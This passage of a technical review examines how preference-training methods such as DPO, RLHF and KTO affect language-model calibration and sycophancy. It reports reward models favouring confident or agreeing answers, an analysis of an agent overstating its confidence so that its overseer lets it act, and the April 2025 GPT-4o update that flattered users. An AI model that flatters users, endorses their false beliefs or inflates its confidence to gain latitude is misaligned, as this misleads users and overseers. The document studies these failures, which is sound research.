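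The opposite problem arises when the reference model strongly prefers a falsehood. Say it gives a myth 1,000 times the probability of the true answer, a log-odds of −6.9 for the truth. If the true answer has a reward advantage of 0.5 and $\beta=0.1$, training adds 5 to the log-odds. The myth is still almost seven times as likely as the truth when the DPO loss reaches its minimum. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude that DPO and RLHF optimize different objectives whenever this happens, which seems too strong. They acknowledge that the ideal RLHF model also prefers the rejected response here, and the proof that the optima coincide doesn't require the reference model to rank the pair correctly. But they are right that a falling DPO loss doesn't show that the model has come to prefer the better answer.

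### Likelihood displacement and the squeezing effect

The DPO loss also doesn't determine the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses, whereas the RLHF objective does. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 has the same DPO loss as one that gives them 0.03 and 0.01 and puts the remaining 0.96 on responses outside the dataset. PPO samples from the model, so its KL penalty would reflect the 0.96.

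In practice, the probability of the chosen response often does fall during DPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2025) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) explain that the probability moves to the response the model already favored most, which is why the shift matters for calibration.

Training that pushes down a rejected token can concentrate probability on the most likely token, which is called the squeezing effect. Suppose four possible tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, and training pushes down the last one. A gradient step of size 1 lowers that token's raw score by 0.98 and raises each other token's score by that token's own probability, so the most likely token gets the largest boost. After the step, the probabilities are 0.81, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.004. The rejected token lost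 only 0.016, but the top token gained 0.11, mostly from the two middle tokens. The effect is strongest when the rejected response was already unlikely.

If the chosen and rejected answers were both single tokens at the same position, DPO's upward push on the chosen one would exactly cancel this side effect. Real responses diverge after a few words, and from then on the two pushes act in different contexts and only partly cancel. Ren and Sutherland leave a full analysis of that case open.

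Ren and Sutherland's experiments fit this account. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 preference pairs. During DPO, the chosen responses, the rejected ones and rephrasings of both all became less likely. But the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen response, summed over positions, rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, a faster rise than SFT had produced for the chosen responses themselves. The squeezing weakened when they first ran SFT on both chosen and rejected responses, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model's responses beat the ordinary DPO model's in 69% of comparisons with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude as judge.

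None of this work measured calibration on questions with known answers, but it does show how overconfidence could arise even if labelers don't prefer confident or familiar answers. Even with perfectly neutral labels, pushing down improbable responses can concentrate probability on the answers the model already rated most likely. This effect is specific to losses that strongly push down responses the model would rarely write. Responses sampled from the current model are more probable, so training on them should cause less of this concentration. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also traces the effect to the push on rejected responses, and recommends changing the optimizer instead of the data.

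### What KTO and ORPO should change

KTO's value function flattens at both ends, but this guards only weakly against extreme confidence. Suppose 80% of labels call a response desirable, and write $u$ for $\beta(r_\theta-z_0)$. With the default weights and $z_0$ held fixed, the expected value is $0.8\,\sigma(u)+0.2\,\sigma(-u)=0.2+0.6\,\sigma(u)$, which keeps rising as $u$ grows. KTO therefore has no finite target once a majority of the labels agree, whereas DPO has one when given an 80% preference. The flattening does slow the model down, since the gradient with respect to $u$ at $u=5$ is less than 3% of its size at $u=0$. How confident a KTO model ends up should therefore depend heavily on the length of training and the learning rate.

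Training on other examples can push a response marked desirable to the flat lower end, where $u$ is very negative. KTO's gradient fades there, while DPO's is strongest. If the response is a rare correct answer in a dataset that mostly favors a popular mistake, KTO will learn the mistake more readily than DPO will.

ORPO's loss includes an ordinary SFT term, which is a proper scoring rule. This term should prevent the worst of likelihood displacement, since it directly penalizes a fall in the probability of the chosen responses. It should also prevent absolute certainty wherever the chosen responses vary, because the log loss is infinite for a chosen response with zero probability.

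But the likelihood of the chosen responses can differ from the likelihood of true answers. We can build a dataset by sampling two answers to each question from the earlier model with a confidence of 0.6 and keeping the one that labelers choose. If they always choose the model's top answer when it appears, they choose it for 84% of the questions ($1-0.4^2$). A model that fits this data perfectly will be 84% confident and 60% accurate. If labelers instead choose the true answer whenever it appears, they choose the top answer for 65% of the questions, and the resulting model is nearly calibrated. The loss is the same in both cases, so the difference in calibration comes from how the data was selected.

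Likelihood training carries its own risk to truthfulness. Ren and Sutherland found that during SFT, the response to one training question also became more likely as an answer to other questions. They suggest that this causes some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with facts from another. ORPO's SFT term should carry the same risk.

### Confidence in words

The predictions above concern the probabilities a model assigns to its answers. When a model states its confidence as a number, that number is part of the response, and training can raise it without changing the answer. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an agent that reports its confidence and receives a Brier score for accuracy. The agent also benefits from reporting high confidence, because its overseer then lets it act.

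If an agent's benefit is proportional to its reported confidence $q$, the agent maximizes $-w_C(q-p)^2+w_A q$, where $p$ is its true chance of success and $w_C$ and $w_A$ are the weights on calibration and on the benefit. The best report is $q=p+w_A/(2w_C)$, capped at 1. With $w_C=1$ and $w_A=0.2$, an agent with a 60% chance of success reports 70%. The same algebra applies to a reward model that scores confident prose more highly. Standard preference training includes no calibration score, so $w_C$ is zero and only the labelers' dislike of misplaced confidence limits the reported confidence.

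### Predictions that experiments can test

1. If labels are indifferent to which answer a response gives, DPO on the model's own samples, PPO and KTO should all leave its sampled confidence about where it was. If labels favor the model's top answer, all of them should raise it. A large difference between algorithms under indifferent labels would count against the reward as the main cause.

2. On identical pairs with one label each, DPO should become more overconfident than IPO, and the gap should widen with more epochs. PPO should also be less overconfident than DPO if its reward model is well regularized.

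3. DPO on responses from another model should sharpen confidence more than DPO on fresh samples from the model in training.

4. If training adds the same bonus to the log-odds of every top answer, ECE should rise while AUROC stays the same, and Platt scaling with a constant of $-1/\beta$ for a one-point bonus should undo the damage. If the bonus varies from question to question for reasons unrelated to truth, AUROC should fall as well.

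5. Where accuracy improves only because the model has sharpened, the gain should appear in single random samples and disappear when the researcher compares each model's most frequent answers.

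## What human raters, AI judges and reward models reward

If the theory is right, the most important thing to know about a preference-trained model is what its training rewarded. Researchers can study this without training a language model, by inspecting the preference labels and the reward models fitted to them. Human raters slightly favor agreement and slightly disfavor hedging, while some reward models favor confidence much more strongly.

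### What people choose

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analyzes 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' preferences. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression trained on these features correctly predicted the crowdworker's choice in 71.3% of held-out pairs, about the same accuracy as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

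Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors that a response would win, though not always the best. Truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, other things being equal. But a 56% chance of winning corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24, and ideal RLHF with $\beta=0.1$ would multiply the odds of the favored response by 11.

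Agreement is often appropriate because users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separated valid user claims from invalid ones. An AI grader judged whether the user's claim was valid, then placed each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. They used this method on HH-RLHF and two other datasets: Chatbot Arena, where users of a public website vote between two models' answers, and Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries. In the table, each gap is the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

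| Dataset | Equally agreeable | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 39.6% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 69.8% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement is much stronger when the user is right. Chatbot Arena voters favored agreement most clearly when the user was wrong about a moral or personal question, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favored pushback in those cases. The same algorithm would therefore get quite different training signals from the three datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't test this by training models on them, and they warn that even a dataset full of valid claims could teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward.

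People also sometimes prefer a well-written falsehood to the truth. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and paired a persuasive answer endorsing each one with an answer that corrected the user and explained why. They chose each persuasive answer by sampling 4,096 from a model and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for misconceptions that Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true. The crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so flattery can't fully explain their mistakes, and some of them probably believed the wrong answer.

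In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four preference datasets for expressions of uncertainty ("I'm not sure, maybe it's…") and certainty ("I'm 100% certain it's…"). Both were slightly more common in rejected texts than in chosen ones. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and expressions of certainty in 2.95% and 2.72%. Raters evidently preferred plain statements to hedged or emphatic ones.

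Plain statements still come across as confident. In a separate experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people playing a trivia game relied on an AI's plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that it called certain. Raters who favor plain statements can therefore make a model sound surer, even if they dislike explicit claims of certainty.

The small penalty on hedges may come from raters preferring correct answers rather than disliking hedging. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine language models to express their confidence on multiple-choice questions, 32% of answers with hedges were right, compared with 53% of answers with expressions of certainty. If hedged answers in the preference datasets are also wrong more often, raters who cared only about correctness would reject them more often.

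### What reward models score highly

A reward model can turn a slight tendency in its data into a large difference in score. Zhou and colleagues tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project, trained on the datasets they had searched. They scored different openings for answers to questions about countries' capitals. Plain openings averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of uncertainty −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap of 5.89 between plain and uncertain openings means a labeler would pick the plain one 99.7% of the time. Real labelers showed a much weaker preference, with hedges only about 12% more common in rejected texts than in chosen ones. But the test scored only opening phrases such as "I think it's", and a reward model's scores on such unusual text may be a poor predictor of its scores on ordinary responses.

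When Sharma and colleagues ran their misconception test on the reward model used to train Claude 2, it scored the persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favors the endorsement, because the correction gave no explanation and the endorsement had already been selected over other responses using a similar reward model. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time.

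The clearest test of whether reward models favor stated confidence keeps the answer fixed and changes only the confidence score attached to it. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added a line stating high confidence (7 to 10 out of 10) or low confidence (0 to 3) to chosen and rejected responses from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. They scored the results with ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a DPO model whose log-ratios serve as rewards. Both models usually scored the high-confidence copy of a response above the low-confidence copy, whether people had chosen or rejected the response. When rejected responses stated high confidence and chosen responses stated low confidence, both models scored the rejected response above the chosen one much more often than they had without the added lines.

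This bias probably doesn't come directly from the labelers. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets rarely contain prompts that ask for a confidence score, so few labelers have judged a response that includes one. The reward models presumably generalized from other features of good responses, and the DPO model did so as readily as the conventional reward model.

### Changing the reward for stated confidence

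Leng and colleagues then changed the reward while keeping PPO. Their first method, PPO-M, gives an existing reward model some further training. Each chosen response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$ appears once with a high confidence score $h$ and once with a low score $l$, and the loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(r(y_w,h)-r(y_w,l)\right)+\log\sigma\left(r(y_l,l)-r(y_l,h)\right)\right].$$

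The reward model learns to score a chosen response higher when it expresses high confidence and a rejected response higher when it expresses low confidence. This needs no answer key, but it assumes that rejected responses are wrong. Leng and colleagues therefore kept only pairs with a large difference in quality wherever the dataset included quality scores, partly to avoid math problems on which both responses reach the same answer.

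Their other method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. It removes the confidence statement, scores the remaining answer as $\hat r$, and compares this score with a running average $\bar r$ of recent rewards. With stated confidence $s$ rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the final reward is

$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5).$$

If an answer scores one point above the average, the model gains 0.8 for stating 90% confidence and loses 0.8 for stating 10%. If the answer scores one point below the average, the gain and loss are swapped. This formula isn't a proper scoring rule, because the reward is linear in the stated confidence $s$. A model maximizes its expected reward by stating 100% confidence whenever it expects to beat the average, even slightly, and 0% whenever it expects to fall short.

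The experiments started from SFT versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. The table gives the ECE of stated confidence for Llama3-8B when it answers without reasoning first. The third column of results is a control that used the ordinary reward model but asked for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn training prompts.

| Test | SFT | PPO | PPO with confidence prompts | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
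| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.803 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| Object Counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
| Professional Knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.332 |

These results don't support a general claim that ordinary PPO made calibration worse than SFT, though Leng and colleagues write that it did. ECE fell on four of the six tests. On Mistral-7B, again without reasoning, it changed by less than 0.02 on every test. A likely explanation is that ordinary PPO training didn't include requests for confidence scores, so the reward model's bias toward high scores had no effect.

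In the control, the reward model's bias could affect training, and the model seems to have learned to claim full confidence almost everywhere. On GSM8K it got 10.5% of the answers right, with an ECE of 0.895 and an AUROC of 0.5. A model with that accuracy would get the same ECE and AUROC if it always said "10 out of 10". The control's ECE also equals its error rate on Object Counting, and very nearly does on the other tests. Because PPO-M differs from this control only in its reward model and has a lower ECE on all six tests, the comparison is good evidence that the reward caused the overconfidence.

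However, the new rewards mostly lowered the models' confidence rather than improving how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. Across the six tests, AUROC for PPO-M and PPO-C ranged from 0.49 to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. On TruthfulQA, PPO-C had the lowest ECE but an AUROC slightly below chance.

The DPO version, CDPO, adds the two confidence terms from PPO-M to the ordinary DPO loss, with log-ratios in place of rewards. Leng and colleagues applied it to a released Mistral-7B model already trained with DPO. They also trained the same model further with ordinary DPO on the same pairs, without confidence scores. These results are also for answers without reasoning.

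| Test | Released DPO model | More ordinary DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.085 | 0.015 | 0.097 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.177 | 0.116 | 0.051 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.291 | 0.212 | 0.104 |
| Professional Knowledge | 0.432 | 0.365 | 0.257 |

Ordinary DPO on the new pairs achieved 38% to 49% of CDPO's improvement on the last three tests and did much better than CDPO on SciQ, so more DPO doesn't necessarily worsen calibration. CDPO also raised AUROC above that of the released model on all six tests, for example from 0.57 to 0.62 on TruthfulQA, while PPO-M and PPO-C did not. This difference can't be attributed to the DPO loss, because CDPO trained the language model directly on labeled examples of high and low confidence, while the PPO models were trained only on scores for their own responses.

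### When optimization increases agreement

A biased reward doesn't always produce a biased model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it does, starting from the ideal RLHF model that multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Write $t=1/\beta$ for the strength of this tilt toward high rewards. Let $g$ be 1 if a response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then training changes the probability of endorsement by

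$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(g,\,e^{tr}\right)}{Z}=\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{Z},$$

where the covariance is over the responses of the model before training, $p$ is that model's probability of agreeing, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{tr}$ among agreeing and correcting responses, and $Z=p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0$. Sycophancy rises exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and the reward gives every agreeing response 0.5 points more than every correction. At $t=1$, $m_1/m_0$ is $e^{0.5}=1.65$, so the probability of agreeing rises to $0.3\times1.65/(0.3\times1.65+0.7)$, or 41%. At $t=4$, the ratio is $e^2=7.39$ and the model agrees 76% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model would learn a gap of 0.5 if 62% of labelers preferred the agreeing response.

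The factor $p(1-p)$ slows the increase when agreement is rare. Under the same reward, a model that initially agrees only 2% of the time would reach 3% at $t=1$ and 13% at $t=4$. Better knowledge before preference training therefore reduces the damage from a biased reward, at least when it makes the model hard to sway.

Because the formula averages $e^{tr}$ and not $r$, a few very high rewards can matter more than the typical reward. Suppose every correction earns 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing responses earn nothing and the tenth, which is unusually charming, earns 2. Corrections have the higher average reward, and at $t=1$ the model still agrees just under 30% of the time, but at $t=4$ it agrees 95% of the time. A developer who checked only average rewards, or only a lightly trained model, would miss the problem.

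Shapira and colleagues also trace the average reward gap back to the labels. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the gap equals the average log-odds that labelers prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one. The gap can be negative even when agreeing responses win most comparisons. For example, if they win 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, they win about 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative.

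They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, since that person is more likely to share the misconception. The results for invalid moral claims fit this conjecture, because Chatbot Arena users vote on responses to their own prompts. But the support is weak, because HH-RLHF has the larger gap over all claims and the datasets differ in many other ways.

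Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to agree with the user and 64 with an instruction to correct the user, then scored all 128 with the reward models. Correction had the higher average reward on most prompts, but agreement had the higher average on roughly 30–40% of them, and slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer.

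The sign of the gap also predicted the effect of optimization. The researchers split the prompts by whether agreement or correction had the higher average reward, then used best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from an SFT model and returns the one with the highest reward. As N grew, agreement with the user became more common on prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and less common on the others. A released PPO model was more sycophantic than its SFT counterpart over the full set, even though corrections had the higher average reward on most prompts. This is consistent with the theory if the prompts that favor agreement have larger gaps or more extreme high rewards, but a single pair of released models can't confirm that explanation.

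Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of responses that endorse a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps agreement at its original level is $\frac{1}{t}\log(m_1/m_0)$, which equals the 0.5-point gap in the first example. They didn't train a model this way, and using the penalty requires a detector that can reliably tell agreement from neutrality.

### The same bias under different optimizers

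Measuring a bias in the reward doesn't show how much of it each algorithm passes on to the model. In the first example, if the reward gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01, the ideal RLHF model at $t=4$ agrees 31% of the time, barely up from 30% before training. Best-of-4 sampling still agrees 76% of the time, because it picks an agreeing response whenever at least one of the four agrees ($1-0.7^4=0.76$). Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the rewards, so the size of the gap has no effect. GRPO has a milder version of this problem. It divides rewards by their spread within each group, so when nothing else varies, a tiny gap produces advantages as large as a big gap does.

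Sharma and colleagues found that optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 responses from an earlier Claude model. Choosing from more responses made the model less likely to change an answer to match the user's belief or to repeat the user's mistakes (in this test, crediting a famous poem to the wrong poet). During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model more often repeated users' mistakes and slanted its feedback toward their tastes.

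These results don't establish that reinforcement learning passes on more of the bias than best-of-N does, because the starting models and training prompts also differed. Sharma and colleagues leave the interaction between reward and optimizer to future work. They also found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so the reward model can't be the only cause. Separating these causes requires training models from the same starting point on the same preferences with different losses, as in the controlled comparisons of sycophancy discussed later.

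### AI judges and the rubrics they follow

An AI judge follows written instructions, so it may not share human raters' biases, but the instructions can introduce others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched about 3,600 values that appear in real conversations with AI models for those most likely to make an AI judge favor sycophantic responses, and chose 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then asked Claude Opus to write a grading rubric for each value, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric penalized responses that "challenge the user's position", and the social harmony rubric rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

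Each value also had an opposite rubric that favored suppressing it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO under each of the 40 rubrics and under a neutral one, then counted how often the trained models wrongly agreed with users on about 3,300 test messages. The average rate was 39.9% with the value emphasized, 37.9% with the neutral rubric and 36.9% with the value suppressed. All 20 pairs differed in the expected direction, and supportiveness had the largest gap, at 6.0 points.

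The average gap between emphasized and suppressed rubrics grew throughout training, from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. It was still growing at the last measurement, so longer training might have widened it further. Shapira and colleagues' formula predicts this pattern when the tilt toward a biased reward gets stronger, and the algorithm and starting model stayed the same throughout.

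The effect is small, even though the researchers deliberately picked values likely to cause problems. When they picked 20 values at random, some emphasized rubrics made the model more sycophantic and others made it less so. The experiment shows that a kindly worded rubric can teach a model to agree too much, but not that AI judges in general favor agreement more than people do. Testing that would require comparing models trained on human labels with models trained on AI labels.

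AI models also did much of the measuring in these studies. GPT-4 labeled the features of human preferences for Sharma and colleagues, and Gemini 3 Flash graded agreement for Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who found that it matched human judgments about 92% of the time. Two other graders agreed on the direction of the gaps in all three human datasets, but the gap for Community Alignment is only 1.5 points, so the grader's errors could affect that result.

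### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a reward change gone wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished rolling out on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the reinforcement learning behind such updates combines weighted reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer.

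This update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Like the reward, the checks before release failed to catch sycophancy. The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which specifically measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company released the update because of the positive user results. After seeing how the model behaved in use, OpenAI changed its standing instructions on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

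OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and the company published no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up signal. But it attributed the problem to the mixture of rewards and mentioned no change of algorithm. If that account is right, a developer can make a widely used model noticeably more sycophantic just by reweighting the rewards, without changing the algorithm.

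## Released models measured before and after preference training

Testing a model before and after preference training is the most direct way to see how the training affects calibration. Many developers release both a base model and an "instruct" model, which has gone through SFT and usually some preference optimization or reinforcement learning. In most comparisons, the instruct model gets more answers right but is also more overconfident. The size of the change varies a lot between model families, and the change is hard to trace to a particular algorithm.

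### The first measurements

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic's base models on multiple-choice questions, using the probability a model gave each answer letter as its confidence. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, as long as the prompt listed the options before asking for an answer.

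Kadavath and colleagues also ran a quick experiment on models trained with RLHF. These models looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing their raw scores by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

One temperature worked for all three tests, which hints at what training had changed. Suppose a calibrated base model answers some two-option questions with confidence 0.6 and others with confidence 0.9. If RLHF rewards correct answers, the top answer averages 0.2 points more reward than the alternative in the first group and 0.8 points more in the second. With $\beta=0.3$, ideal RLHF raises the two confidences to 0.75 and 0.99, and a temperature of 2.5 brings them back to 0.61 and 0.88. If training instead adds a flat 1.5 to the log-odds of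 every top answer, the same temperature leaves confidences of 0.68 and 0.81, so the first group is overconfident and the second underconfident. The success of a single temperature therefore fits a reward for correctness better than a flat bonus for the base model's top answer, although three calibration plots are weak evidence for either.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the best-known figures. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after it. The plot labels the post-trained model "ppo", but OpenAI also used extra SFT data and rewards from GPT-4 classifiers that followed written rules, so PPO was only one part of what changed.

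Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) measured confidence differently in *Just Ask for Calibration*. They tested five chat models on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA (general trivia), 1,000 from SciQ and all 817 from TruthfulQA. They measured confidence by agreement among ten sampled answers, by asking the model to state the probability that its answer was right, and by asking it for four guesses with a probability for each and using the most likely one. Each cell in the table gives the ECE for sampled confidence, stated confidence with one guess, and stated confidence with four guesses.

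| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 / 0.068 / 0.054 | 0.256 / 0.234 / 0.065 | 0.451 / 0.389 / 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 / 0.041 | 0.219 / 0.201 / 0.056 | 0.445 / 0.350 / 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 / 0.075 | 0.216 / 0.265 / 0.151 | 0.432 / 0.440 / 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 / 0.048 | 0.409 / 0.345 / 0.274 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 / 0.069 | 0.266 / 0.196 / 0.105 | 0.405 / 0.386 / 0.231 |

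Stated confidence usually had the lower ECE, but on SciQ and TruthfulQA most of the improvement came from asking for four guesses. With one guess, stated confidence did worse than sampled confidence on SciQ for both Claude models. A lower ECE didn't always mean more informative confidence. On TriviaQA, the stated confidence of Claude 1 and Llama 2 was worse than sampled confidence at identifying the questions that the model could answer accurately.

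Tian and colleagues didn't ask any base models to state their confidence, so this result can't show that RLHF leaves stated confidence intact, although researchers sometimes cite it as evidence for that. They did compare the token probabilities of Llama 2 70B before and after RLHF, and found that RLHF generally made both ECE and the ranking of answers worse. Rescaling can't restore a damaged ranking, so this finding is less hopeful than Anthropic's.

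A single temperature also corrected less of the miscalibration in their tests, reducing ECE for GPT-4's sampled answers on TruthfulQA only from 0.445 to 0.334. The confidence measure may be part of the reason, since ten identical samples give a confidence of exactly 1, which no temperature can lower. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported that the size of the calibration shift after RLHF varies, and trained a small add-on that predicts a separate temperature for each token. It improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks.

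### Hundreds of tests on open-ended questions

People rarely give a chatbot multiple-choice options, so Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations with open-ended questions. They tested base and instruct models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o), GSM8K, and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level math problems). They sampled 50 responses to each question, measured the model's confidence as the share that gave the most common answer, and counted the model as right if that answer was correct.

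When base models answered directly, in a few words or a full sentence, nearly all of them were well calibrated, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Many instruct models were miscalibrated, and these were usually overconfident.

One set of three models comes closer to isolating the effect of the training method. Mistral-7B-v0.1 is the base model, zephyr-7b-sft-full adds SFT, and zephyr-7b-dpo-full adds SFT and then DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were better calibrated. Since SFT also turns a base model into an assistant, this suggests that the damage doesn't come simply from learning to answer in an assistant's style. The result also agrees with the theory that log loss protects calibration and preference losses don't. But the set includes no model trained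 from the same SFT model with PPO or KTO, so it doesn't show that DPO is worse than the alternatives.

Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before answering, worsened calibration even without preference training. Base models that reasoned first were underconfident on both math sets. If 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the right answer and the other 20 go wrong in various ways, the most common answer is right, but its confidence, the share of attempts that reach it, is only 0.6. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, often by a similarly modest margin.

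Nakkiran and colleagues had expected the problem, reasoning that a model can't predict its final answer before working through the steps. To test this explanation, they trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's final answers on GSM8K from the question alone. The models were well calibrated where the add-on predicted well. The prediction errors were largest, and calibration was worst, in the chain-of-thought tests and in the smallest model when it answered in full sentences.

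Training that concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers can therefore improve calibration if the model was already underconfident. Instruct models that reasoned before answering were still underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2, so generalizing from either dataset to the other would get the direction of the error wrong.

### The chat format and a model's own answers

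Researchers usually test instruct models with a chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into user and assistant turns, and base models without one. The template could therefore cause some of the overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the template's effect from that of training by also testing instruct models without the template, using letter probabilities on MMLU. The last column gives the instruct model's error rate with the template.

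| Model | Base ECE | Instruct ECE, no template | Instruct ECE, chat template | Instruct error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |

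On average, ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.193 without the template and to 0.220 with it. The template therefore accounts for about a sixth of the total increase, and the training for the rest.

Comparing ECE with error rate shows large differences between the model families. A model that is always certain of its chosen answer has an ECE equal to its error rate. Both Gemma models are at or near that limit and the Qwen models are not far below it, so their letter probabilities give little warning of mistakes. The ECE of each Llama model is only about half its error rate. All six are "instruct" models, so studying only Llama would lead to quite different conclusions about how much harm post-training does than studying only Gemma.

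Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested stated confidence, and they included the base models. They proposed each of the four options in turn and asked for the model's confidence in it as a percentage. The average ECE was 0.39 for base models and 0.61 for instruct models in the chat format. A model that always claimed 100% would score 0.75, since three of the four options are wrong. These figures are not comparable with those of Tian and colleagues, who asked only about answers the model had chosen. They suggest, however, that post-training can harm the calibration of stated confidence as well as that of token probabilities.

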